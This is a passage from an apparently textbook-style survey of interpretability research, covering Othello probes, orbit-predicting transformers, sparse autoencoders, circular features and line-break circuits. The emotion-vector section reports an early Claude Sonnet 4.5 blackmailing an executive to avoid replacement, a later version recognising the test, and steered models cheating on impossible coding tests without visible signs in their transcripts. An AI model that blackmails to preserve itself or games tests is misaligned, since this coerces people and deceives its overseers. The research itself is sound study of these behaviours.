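To find out whether the trained model used the encoded board state, Li and colleagues edited it. If a probe classified the disc on E6 as white, they adjusted the activation in small steps until the probe classified it as black. They repeated the adjustment after each later layer. They then compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, counting legal moves missed and illegal moves included as errors. The model averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 positions, compared with 2.68 without the edits.

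A second set of 1,000 edits produced boards that no legal game can reach. The average fell from 2.59 errors to 0.06. A model that had only learned which moves tend to follow which would have had no basis for its predictions here, since no sequence of moves leads to these positions. The edited model predicted almost exactly the right set of moves, which an arbitrary disturbance would be very unlikely to produce.

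The linear probes failed because of the labels they were trained on. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) replaced "black", "white" and "empty" with "mine", "yours" and "empty", since the model plays both sides in turn. With the new labels, a linear probe correctly identified the state of up to 99.6% of squares, against 75.0% with the old ones. Always guessing the most common state of each square at that point in the game would have given 61.8%. The two sets of labels contain the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is. But to tell whether a disc is black, a probe would have to combine whether it is "mine" or "yours" with whose turn it is, and a linear classifier cannot combine them in the way required. A researcher who had tried only the original labels might have concluded that the model had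 no simple representation of the board.

The new directions also made editing easier, because Nanda and colleagues could add one vector to the residual stream at each layer instead of making many small adjustments there. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors on average, and erasing a disc left 0.02. They also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped, and subtracting it reduced the errors from 1.686 to 0.486. This effect was clear, though weaker than the result for the board itself.

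Later experiments extended the finding to other networks. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on an Othello model with a single layer. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard trained seven language models of different designs on the game. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without labelled examples, and high similarity between the features of different models. The board representation is therefore not an accident of one training run, but the reported accuracy does not measure whether the models use it.

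### World model or local rules

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) repeats the usual account that the model first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to work out the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this order by comparing the earliest layer at which their probes got every square right with the earliest layer at which the model's predictions were all correct. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board, and more often towards the end. Late in the game, most of the few empty squares are legal moves, so the model may have a simpler way to find them. Yet editing the model's representation of the board still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit. The researchers suggested that the model contains several circuits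 for finding legal moves.

In 2024, other researchers tried to work out how the model computes the board. Their best guess was that it combines many independent rules, each about a small part of the board. For example, if someone has played on A4 and the squares B4 and C4 are occupied, one rule makes the model more likely to represent B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the result. Programmers would normally write an Othello program that keeps a board in memory and updates it after every move.

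A transformer has trouble working like that program. Nanda and colleagues point out that updating the board one move at a time could take one layer per move, or about 60 for a full game, and this model has eight. It has to work out the position largely in parallel, and many overlapping local rules may be close to the best way it can do that. Using such rules is therefore compatible with representing the board. The probes and edits are strong evidence for a "world model" if the term means a set of internal variables that track the position and determine the predicted moves, but they are not enough if it means a compact, general understanding of the game that the network could apply to new problems.

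*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Keyon Vafa and other researchers, tests the more demanding idea by examining only behaviour. A model should allow the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same position, and at least some different continuations after sequences that lead to different positions. The Othello model trained on random games did well on both tests.

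Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, used a harder test, which examines how a model learns a new task. They gave each Othello position a random label, 0 or 1, trained the model further on a small number of labelled games, and checked the labels it predicted for other games. A model that relies on the board should predict the same label for two games that reach the same position. The transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703 on this measure, where 1 is perfect, and a transformer without that previous training scored 0.708. The Othello-trained model did worse than the other (0.624 against 0.843) on a second measure, which tested whether it gave different answers for different positions. Further analysis suggests this was because the models tended to treat positions as equivalent if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers trained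 models of another design, Mamba, to output the board, the boards were often wrong but still implied the correct legal moves.

These results do not contradict the editing experiments, which measured something different. Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues judged their edits by the legal moves, so they could not have detected whether the model ignores parts of the position that don't affect legality. Vafa and colleagues argue that when several summaries of a game are decodable, a standard probe cannot identify which one the model uses. Their own test is also limited, because further training changes the weights, and a model might fail to build on a board representation that it uses for its original task.

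### Models trained on planetary orbits

Vafa and colleagues also studied a case in which scientists know the underlying law exactly. They simulated planets moving around stars and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions. Its predictions for new orbits accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the data ($R^2 > 0.9999$). They wanted to know whether it had learned anything like Newton's law, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them.

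To find out, they trained the model further to output the force on each planet. For the solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the model predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 simulated solar systems and ran a program that searches for a formula to fit the predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, and none was Newton's. One depended only on a planet's mass and not on distance. The same procedure recovered the correct law every time for a comparison model given the true masses, velocities and relative positions, which rules out the formula search as the cause of the wrong formulas. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaved as if it had pieced together separate rules for different cases.

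Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a more basic problem inside the same trained model. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the vectors for neighbouring intervals were unrelated, so the model had to learn from data which intervals were close together. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the learned vectors with an $R^2$ of only about 0.86, and points on a circular orbit ended up in four fuzzy clusters. A model with such imprecise coordinates cannot calculate distances accurately, and it needs them to calculate gravitational forces.

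In small experiments with simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that the map improved with more training data and became worse with more intervals. If $D$ is the amount of data and $V$ the number of intervals, the remaining error followed

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}.$$

Doubling the number of intervals multiplies the error by about 2.5, and making up for that takes slightly more than twice the data. At larger scales the benefit of more data levelled off. A simpler solution was to give the model the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small prediction errors then tended to build up over an orbit, but adding noise to the inputs during training made the model more robust.

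The amount of history the model saw affected what it learned. With a long history, the transformer fitted an ellipse to the past positions and continued the curve, as Kepler might have done. When the researchers restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of the forces. This is plausible because, under Newton's law, the current and previous positions are enough to determine the next one over short time steps.

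Liu and colleagues used idealised orbits of one planet around a fixed sun, a simpler problem than the original. Their experiments still show that the first negative result does not hold for all transformers. Two models can predict orbits accurately by different methods, and the form of the data and the length of the history can affect which method a model learns. Researchers can tell the two methods apart only by examining the models' internals or testing the models on a new task.

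### Emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In Othello and orbital mechanics, researchers can calculate the correct state for every input, but they can't do this for the concepts that a model such as Claude learns from text. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, still applied the same combination of reading and editing to Claude Sonnet 4.5.

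The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each one they had the model write 1,200 short stories, 12 on each of 100 topics, in which a character feels that emotion. They recorded the residual stream while the model processed the stories, starting at the 50th token so that the emotion would have had time to become clear. They averaged these activations over all the stories for one emotion and subtracted the average across emotions:

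$$v_e = \bar{h}_e - \bar{h}_{\text{all}}.$$

The subtraction removes what all the stories have in common. To filter out other patterns unrelated to emotion, the researchers also recorded activations on emotionally neutral text, found the directions that accounted for half of the variation in those activations, and removed those directions from the emotion vectors.

Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the vectors did more than detect emotional words. In one test, a user mentions having taken Tylenol, and only the dose varies. When the dose rose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, although the user sounded cheerful in both cases. This suggests that the vector responds to the meaning of the situation. The researchers stress that their findings do not imply that the model has subjective experience.

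For a first causal test, the researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64 and turned the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Without steering, the ratings ran from 583, for helping to defraud elderly people, to at least 2,465, for being trusted with something important to someone. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have high ratings, and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to have low ones. The researchers then steered the model while it processed half of the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. Across 35 vectors, a vector's correlation with the original preferences closely predicted the effect of steering with it (r = 0.85). Steering this strong, at half the average size of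 the activations, might simply disrupt the model, but disruption alone would not be expected to produce the same pattern.

Weaker steering had large effects on more serious behaviour. In one test, the model plays an email assistant that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. The final version was unsuitable for the experiment because it recognised the test so often that it did not blackmail anyone. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5% of the average activation size raised the early version's blackmail rate to 72%, and subtracting it reduced the rate to 0%. Adding the "calm" vector reduced the rate to 0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66%. The fall to 0% is the better evidence that the unsteered model's blackmail depended on these representations.

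The effects were similar on seven programming tasks whose tests no legitimate solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat, for instance by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The cheating rate rose from about 5% when the "desperate" vector was strongly suppressed to about 70% when it was strongly added. In one example, the steered model cheated without any sign of desperation in its text, so reading the transcript would not have revealed the vector's influence.

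Other results show that adding more of a vector does not always produce more of a behaviour. A little of the "angry" vector increased blackmail, but more of it reduced the rate, because the model revealed the affair to the whole company and so gave up its leverage. Measuring only the blackmail rate would wrongly suggest that the model's behaviour had improved. Both "happy" and "sad" reduced blackmail, so positive or negative mood cannot explain the effect. Sofroniew and colleagues also say that emotion concepts are only one of many causes of these behaviours.

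They also trained a probe to test whether the model keeps a continuous record of a character's emotion, even when that emotion has no bearing on the current text. The training data was generated dialogues in which characters expressed, hid or did not mention what they felt. Guessing among the 15 emotions would have been right 6.7% of the time, and the probe was right between 38.6% and 82.6% of the time on dialogues it had not seen. But when the researchers ran it on ordinary documents, the passages with the highest scores had little emotional content. The probe had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues. Testing it on unseen dialogues from the same dataset could not reveal this, since they had the same quirks.

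### When an intervention gives the wrong answer

An ablation may have no effect because another part of the network makes up for it. Suppose either of two attention heads can supply the information that an answer depends on, and the second becomes active only when the first is inactive. Removing either head alone leaves the answer unchanged, but removing both makes it wrong. A researcher who tested one head at a time would conclude that neither matters. Testing pairs would reveal the backup in this case, but a network with 100 heads has 4,950 pairs, and even testing all of them could miss a head that has more than one backup.

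The Othello model reversed some edits in a similar way. In one example, Li and colleagues flipped the disc on C4 at the fifth layer, but by the sixth the probe reported the original colour again. Later layers could still access information from before the edit and use it to restore the board. The change lasted only when the researchers repeated it at later layers. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit multiple layers to change the predicted moves. They suggested that old information might remain in the residual stream, or that the network might actively repair itself, as other researchers had observed in language models. Editing only one layer might have led researchers to conclude that the model did not use its representation of the board.

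Interventions can also produce effects that are not part of the network's normal operation. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described how this can happen when researchers patch a single direction. For example, an activation might have two entries. The first is 1 for spiders and −1 for dogs, but no later part of the network uses it. The second would strongly affect the answer, but it is 0 for every normal input. The network therefore does not use this activation to tell spiders from dogs.

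Now a researcher patches the direction that points equally along both entries, $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The spider activation is (1, 0) and the dog activation is (−1, 0), and their components along $v$ differ by $\sqrt{2}$. To give the dog activation the spider's component, she adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1)$, which results in

$$(-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).$$

The second entry is now 1, a value it never has in ordinary use, and the answer changes. This happens because the unused first entry determined the size of the patch, which activated a normally dormant part of the network. She could wrongly conclude that she has found the direction the network uses to represent spiders. Makelov, Lange and Nanda found the same effect in language models, in tasks such as recalling facts.

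The researcher can detect the illusion in this example by patching the whole activation. This gives (1, 0), a normal value, and the answer does not change. She can also remove from $v$ the part that later layers ignore, which leaves the direction (0, 1). The spider and dog activations are both 0 along this direction, so patching it does nothing.

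## Finding the concepts a network uses and how they are arranged

The experiments on Othello and emotions started from lists that people wrote in advance, one of 64 squares and the other of 171 words. A probe can't find a concept that is missing from the list, and a network may use concepts that nobody would think to include. Other methods start from the activations and look for recurring patterns, which researchers then have to name.

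### Neurons with several meanings

The simplest of these methods is to examine one neuron at a time. A researcher runs the network on a large body of text, collects the passages that activate the neuron most strongly, and looks for what they have in common. This would work well if every neuron had one meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal image classifier in which each neuron would respond to a single visual property, such as the colour red.

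Many real neurons are polysemantic. For example, the passages that activate one neuron most strongly might include both legal citations and recipes. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic only if changing its activation also affects the network's behaviour on both topics. This causes a practical problem, because switching off the neuron to suppress the citations also disturbs the recipes.

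### More features than dimensions

Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because features that outnumber the neurons have to share them. A space with $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ exactly perpendicular directions, but vastly more if they can be nearly perpendicular.

The overlap of two directions of length 1 is their dot product, which is 0 if they are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. Two random directions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.02 in 2,500 dimensions. The probability that they overlap by more than some limit $\delta$ is at most $2e^{-d\delta^2/2}$. Since $m$ directions form about $m^2/2$ pairs, the expected number of pairs over the limit is at most $m^2 e^{-d\delta^2/2}$. If this is below 1, some set of $m$ directions has no such pair. That holds whenever

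$$m < e^{d\delta^2/4}.$$

With 2,500 dimensions and a limit of 0.2, the right-hand side is $e^{25}$, or about 72 billion.

Overlap between features causes interference. When a later layer takes the dot product of the activation with one feature's direction, it gets that feature's strength plus a small contribution from every other active feature. If $k$ other features are active at strength 1 and their overlaps are random, these contributions typically add up to about $\sqrt{k/d}$. With 20 active features that is 0.09, which is small compared with a signal of 1. With 10,000 it is 2, and the signal is lost. The network can therefore store a huge number of features as long as few of them are active at once. This is plausible for language, because a sentence about spiders rarely also contains percentages, Spanish verbs and unclosed brackets.

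An example with three features in two dimensions shows the trade-off. The directions of features A, B and C are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), so each pair has a dot product of −0.5. The network reads all three features by taking dot products and replacing negative results with zero.

| Active features | Activation | Dot products with A, B, C | Final reading |
|---|---|---|---|
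| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone is read perfectly, two active features each appear at half strength, and all three together cancel out. The first neuron helps represent all three features, so it is polysemantic.

The network could instead give A and B perpendicular directions and ignore C. If each feature is active independently with probability $p$, ignoring C gives an average squared error of $p$. Storing all three gives an error of $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$, which is smaller when $p$ is below about 0.46. At $p = 0.01$, storing all three reduces the error by a factor of about 66.

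Small trained networks behave in much the same way. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, networks with two dimensions for five features represented only the two most important features when all five were often active, and more when they were rarely active. In larger examples, the features formed regular shapes such as pentagons and tetrahedra, though the researchers suspected that these shapes were partly peculiar to their toy model.

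Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to represent each feature separately.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sums of a few directions from a long list, a researcher can try to recover the list. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) attempts this for one place in the network, such as the residual stream after layer 7. It has two parts. The encoder turns an activation $h$ into a long list $z$ of feature strengths, and the decoder uses the strengths to rebuild the activation:

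$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and together the columns are called the dictionary. A dictionary usually has several times as many features as the activation has entries. In the original design, training minimises

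$$L = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i,$$

averaged over a large number of activations. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets how hard it pushes. The columns of the decoder have to keep a length of 1. Otherwise training could shrink every strength and lengthen the columns to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making the list any sparser.

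The penalty also makes feature strengths come out too low. For a single feature with a true strength of $x$, minimising $(x - z)^2 + \lambda z$ gives $z = x - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, a true strength of 5 comes out as 4.5. Newer designs avoid this shrinkage. A Top-k SAE drops the penalty and keeps the $k$ largest strengths, commonly between 32 and 150. Batch Top-k applies the limit to a batch of inputs as a whole, so that complicated inputs can use more features. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each feature and leave strengths above it unchanged. Barez and colleagues warn that better reconstruction at the same sparsity does not reliably make an SAE more useful for other tasks.

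The trained dictionary has no labels, so researchers collect the inputs that activate a feature and ask a person or a language model to describe what they share. They can then test how well the description separates new inputs that activate the feature from inputs that do not. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with 100 inputs of each kind for the features of two dictionaries with about 32,000 entries each. The average score was 0.72, where 1 is perfect, and a quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62. Many labels are therefore only rough guides to what activates a feature.

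### What the dictionaries contain

In October 2023, Anthropic published a large set of interpretable features from a one-layer transformer. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at the company extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, and reported that some features appeared relevant to safety. OpenAI researchers trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-4. Work on this scale has found millions of features, many of which come much closer than neurons to having a single meaning. Researchers have since released ready-made feature dictionaries for open models such as Gemma and Llama.

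Features range from the trivial to the abstract. Paulo and Belrose list one for percent signs, one for adverbs of frequency such as "often", and one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Others represent distress or a model's awareness that it is being evaluated. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Der, Kamath and Thompson complain that many features are "boring" for safety purposes because they concern syntax or particular words. An ordinary SAE also produces a new list of active features at every token, and a transcript can contain thousands of tokens, so there are too many activations to read.

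One solution is to average the residual stream over a whole turn of a conversation and train the SAE on the averages. In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the model wrongly answered 95. The strongest features of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature of the turn-averaged SAE was about incorrect answers to number puzzles. Averaging preserves the gist of a turn but loses its details. Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as a judge, preferred the turn-averaged features as a complete description of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick out the right turn from ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with those features and 95% with the ordinary ones.

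### Missed cases and changing dictionaries

Some dictionary entries, called dead features, never activate. Barez and colleagues report that these can make up 10–50% of a poorly tuned dictionary. Larger dictionaries tend to split features. Splitting is helpful when a single feature for "bank" becomes separate features for investment banks and river banks, but not when it becomes several features that respond to the word regardless of its meaning.

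Feature absorption is harder to notice. For example, a feature seems to represent words that start with S, but it doesn't activate on "short" because a separate feature for "short" already includes part of its direction. The three-feature example shows how a sparsity penalty can encourage this. When A and B are both active, the activation is (0.5, 0.87), which has a length of 1. Describing it as A plus B incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$, while a fourth dictionary entry in the direction (0.5, 0.87) would incur only $\lambda$. If the SAE learns that entry, feature A no longer activates on inputs that contain both A and B. Anyone using A as a detector would miss those inputs, even though the network still represents A there.

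Such gaps may be one reason DeepMind's probes built on SAE features mostly failed to beat ordinary linear probes in 2025. An ordinary probe uses the full activation, including whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

The features in a dictionary also depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its closest counterpart in the other dictionary pointed in a similar direction (a dot product of at least 0.7). The two dictionaries shared 42% of their features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where each dictionary had 131,000 entries. When they trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each appeared in none of the others. Agreement rose with longer training, fell with larger dictionaries, and was higher for the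 older SAE design, which penalizes feature strength, than for Top-k.

Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One, for country names in Supreme Court citations, had a description that scored 0.865, yet its closest match in the second dictionary was a poorly defined feature for characters inside longer words. Each dictionary therefore misses interpretable features that another training run would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a complete list of the features "truly used" by the model.

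In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 to find out what distinguishes the unstable features. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. This is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, which fits their finding that smaller dictionaries agree more. Most features reappeared either almost always (stable) or almost never (unstable). Unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and 38.9% of their automatic descriptions mentioned "substring", compared with 11.3% for stable ones. Removing unstable features did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable features to compensate for how rarely they are active.

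The unstable features changed individually from run to run, but as a group they occupied much the same region of the space each time. For example, in a three-dimensional part of the space, one SAE might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another might learn (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). No direction in the first set has a dot product above 0.67 with any in the second, so none would count as a match, but both sets span the same three dimensions. Different runs may often find the same important region but divide it into features differently.

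### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues defend SAEs in *Position* (2025), arguing that they lose to simpler methods on tasks where the concept is already known, such as detecting it or steering towards it, but succeed when the task is to discover unknown concepts. For example, an auditor might use an SAE to find an unexpected concept that biases a model's decisions, and a medical researcher might find one that predicts a patient's outcome.

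The best support for this position comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line of text. The researchers first tried probes and patching alone and made little progress. They had not realised that the model represents the current position in the line separately from the line's width, or that the width appears only at the tokens that end a line. They discovered both through SAE-like features. But dozens of features seemed vaguely related to line breaks, and reading the passages that activated them didn't show how they differed. The researchers worked out what each feature did only by testing it on artificial text in which they controlled the line width.

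### Days of the week on a circle

SAE features can also reveal how concepts are arranged. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped features that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the activations using only one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2, the plot for one group showed the days of the week in order around a circle. Plots for other groups showed the same arrangement for months and for the years of the 20th century.

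Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if it splits into independent parts, as a location roughly splits into latitude and longitude, or into parts that are never active together. A circle doesn't split in either way, because each of its two coordinates restricts the other. If the first is at its maximum, for example, the second has to be zero. The researchers scored 1,000 groups in GPT-2 by how badly they fitted these two descriptions, and the groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th.

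To test whether models use the circles, the researchers gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers assigned day number $a$ the point

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi a}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{7}\right)$$

and trained a probe to find the plane in which the activations matched these points. They then moved the activation at "Monday" to the point for another day and replaced everything outside the plane with its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. The models evidently read the starting day from the circle. GPT-2 has a circle too but got only 8 of the 49 right, so having the arrangement doesn't guarantee that a model can calculate with it.

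In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that a related model, Llama 3.1 8B, answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converting 14 into February, rather than by turning a circle of months six steps. When they copied the relevant part of an activation from the prompt "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied from the months question into an addition prompt, it tended to answer "14". The same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP, carried out the addition for weekdays, months, hours and plain numbers. A circle for the answer appeared only in layers 22 to 25, after the model had done the sum.

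These results are compatible because Engels and colleagues changed the starting day but did not test how the model adds to it. An orderly shape in the activations shows how a model stores a concept, but the algorithm that uses the concept may have a different structure.

A ring of points also does not show that the gaps between them mean anything. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifted the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous representation of time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced the shifts in Llama 3.1 8B but found that clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

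They then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation up to halfway towards the next day. This changed the time the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. Equally large moves in a direction outside the circle's plane made it 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, so the model stores the time of day mostly outside that plane. Prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday" moved the activation towards the centre of the circle, along the line for one of the two days, so uncertainty about the day did not fill the gaps between days either.

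Gupta and colleagues also moved the activation around the circle at a steady speed in layer 2. Activations in later layers changed little near each day and quickly in between, as if the model had seven separate states. Earlier researchers had found smooth changes, but they had edited a layer close to the output, where changes pass almost directly into the word scores. A circle for colours might behave differently, because weekdays are separate categories in ordinary language.

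### How Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line

The line-break study followed a curved representation through a whole computation. Old emails, court rulings and source code often have a fixed maximum line width, and a model trained on such text learns to predict where the lines end. In one prompt from the study, lines are at most 50 characters wide, and the last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42. Adding a space and "aluminum" would make 51, so the model should start a new line. If the line were about element 50, adding a space and "tin" would make only 46, which fits. The width isn't given in the prompt, and the tokens the model receives don't come with character counts.

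**Counting the characters.** The embeddings contain the approximate length of each token. Several attention heads in the first layer use the last line break as a reference point. Each head attends only to the line break for a certain number of tokens, then gradually spreads its attention over the recent tokens. This pattern provides an estimate of how many tokens the line contains. The head converts the estimate to characters at about four per token, with a correction if the recent tokens are unusually long or short. Different heads cover different distances. The combined output of the five most important heads in the first layer predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and using 11 heads from the first two layers raised this to 0.97.

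**Placing the count on a curve.** Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages form a twisting curve. Six dimensions capture 95% of its variation. Ten dictionary features divide the curve into overlapping stretches. At "called", for instance, two features were active, one covering counts of about 35 to 55 and the other about 45 to 65. A linear probe also predicted the count very well, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, so a researcher who used only the probe might have missed the curve and concluded that the model represents the count along a single direction.

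The curve keeps neighbouring counts distinguishable in a small space without making any activation very large. If the model placed all 150 counts along a single direction, the activations for the highest counts would have to be enormous to keep neighbours far enough apart. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would take up 150 dimensions.

**Comparing the count with the width.** The model also counts the characters between earlier line breaks and stores the line width at the line-break tokens, on a similar curve. Attention heads that the researchers call boundary heads compare the two. A simplified version with a circle shows how. Suppose that each character corresponds to 2 degrees, so that a count $i$ has the angle $2i$ and a width $k$ the angle $2k$. The dot product of the two points is greatest when $i = k$, which is too late to be useful. If the head's weights first turn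 the count forward by $2\varepsilon$ degrees, the dot product becomes

$$\cos\bigl(2^\circ \times (k - i - \varepsilon)\bigr),$$

which is greatest when $\varepsilon$ characters remain. With $\varepsilon = 8$ and a width of 50, the head attends most strongly to the line break when the count is 42, as in the example. The same weights work for any line width. With only one dimension, multiplying count and width would give a number that keeps rising along the line, with no peak near the end.

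On this simple circle, the peak would be too broad, because being five characters off reduces the dot product only from 1 to 0.985. The real curve bends more sharply through its six dimensions, so the dot product falls faster. The best-matching points for count and width had a similarity of almost 1 in the space where a boundary head compares them, and about 0.25 in the residual stream.

One boundary head is not enough to estimate how many characters of space are left. The output of one head, for example, was similar with 5 and with 17 characters remaining. Other heads turn the curve by different amounts and respond most to changes in other ranges of remaining characters. The sum of the heads' outputs traces a two-dimensional curve on which the possible numbers of remaining characters are evenly spaced.

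**Checking whether the next word fits.** Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the likely next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces. If each is simplified to a single axis, the two values form a point $(r, \ell)$, where $r$ is the space left and $\ell$ is the length of the word. The word fits if $r \geq \ell$, so the straight line $r = \ell$ separates the points where the word fits from those where the model should start a new line. A flat boundary of this kind, calculated from average activations, identified line breaks in real text with a score of 0.91, compared with 0.5 for guessing. In the aluminum prompt, the features for "say aluminum" and for the approaching end of the line together activate a feature that makes a new line more likely and "aluminum" less likely.

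Several experiments support this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace for the count substantially damaged predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing the activation's component for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model broke the line. The researchers also created a kind of optical illusion using the symbols "@@", which mark positions in files that list changes to source code. Some of the counting heads attend to these symbols in such files. Inserting "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length drew these heads' attention away from the line break and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs the researchers tested had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly pairs used in code or as separators.

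Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines into one estimate, or how it handles a next word made up of several tokens.

### Curves and single directions

Engels and colleagues split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims: that every feature is a single direction, and that an activation is a sum of a few features. The circles and the counting curve are evidence against the first claim. The second can survive if features may have several dimensions:

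$$h \approx \sum_i V_i\, f_i.$$

Here $f_i$ is a short list of numbers, such as the two coordinates of a weekday, and the matrix $V_i$ maps that list into its own small part of the activation space. A single direction is the special case where $f_i$ is one number, so the directions for Othello discs remain valid. The network can still process a curve with ordinary matrix multiplication, as the boundary heads do.

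An SAE can reconstruct a curve accurately and still make it hard to recognise. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that SAEs mix two ways of representing a curve. In one, a few features span the space that contains the whole curve and always activate together. In the other, each feature covers a short stretch, and some stretches get more features than they need. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this explains part of the instability between training runs, since a curve can be cut up in many equally good ways. It could also explain why steering with one feature often works poorly. For example, adding more of the feature for 35 to 55 characters moves the activation off the curve in a straight line, whereas higher counts lie further along the curve.

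Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten features and the curve as two valid descriptions of the same representation. The features are easier to discover because an algorithm finds them without being told what to look for, but they break the computation into many small interactions, a burden the researchers call a "complexity tax". The curve gives a much shorter explanation, but to draw it they had to know that the variable was a character count and produce text for every value from 1 to 150. They had no comparable scale for the step that selects "aluminum" as the next word, and relied on features alone there.

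## Reading a model's intermediate reasoning as words

The features in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary have no labels, so the line-break researchers had to write artificial text to find out what each one did. Methods called lenses avoid this step by translating the activation at each layer and position into a ranked list of tokens from the model's vocabulary.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

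A language model normally applies its unembedding matrix $W_U$ only to the residual stream after the last layer. In 2020 a blogger writing as nostalgebraist applied it to earlier layers too. This method is the logit lens, named after the scores (logits) that softmax converts into probabilities:

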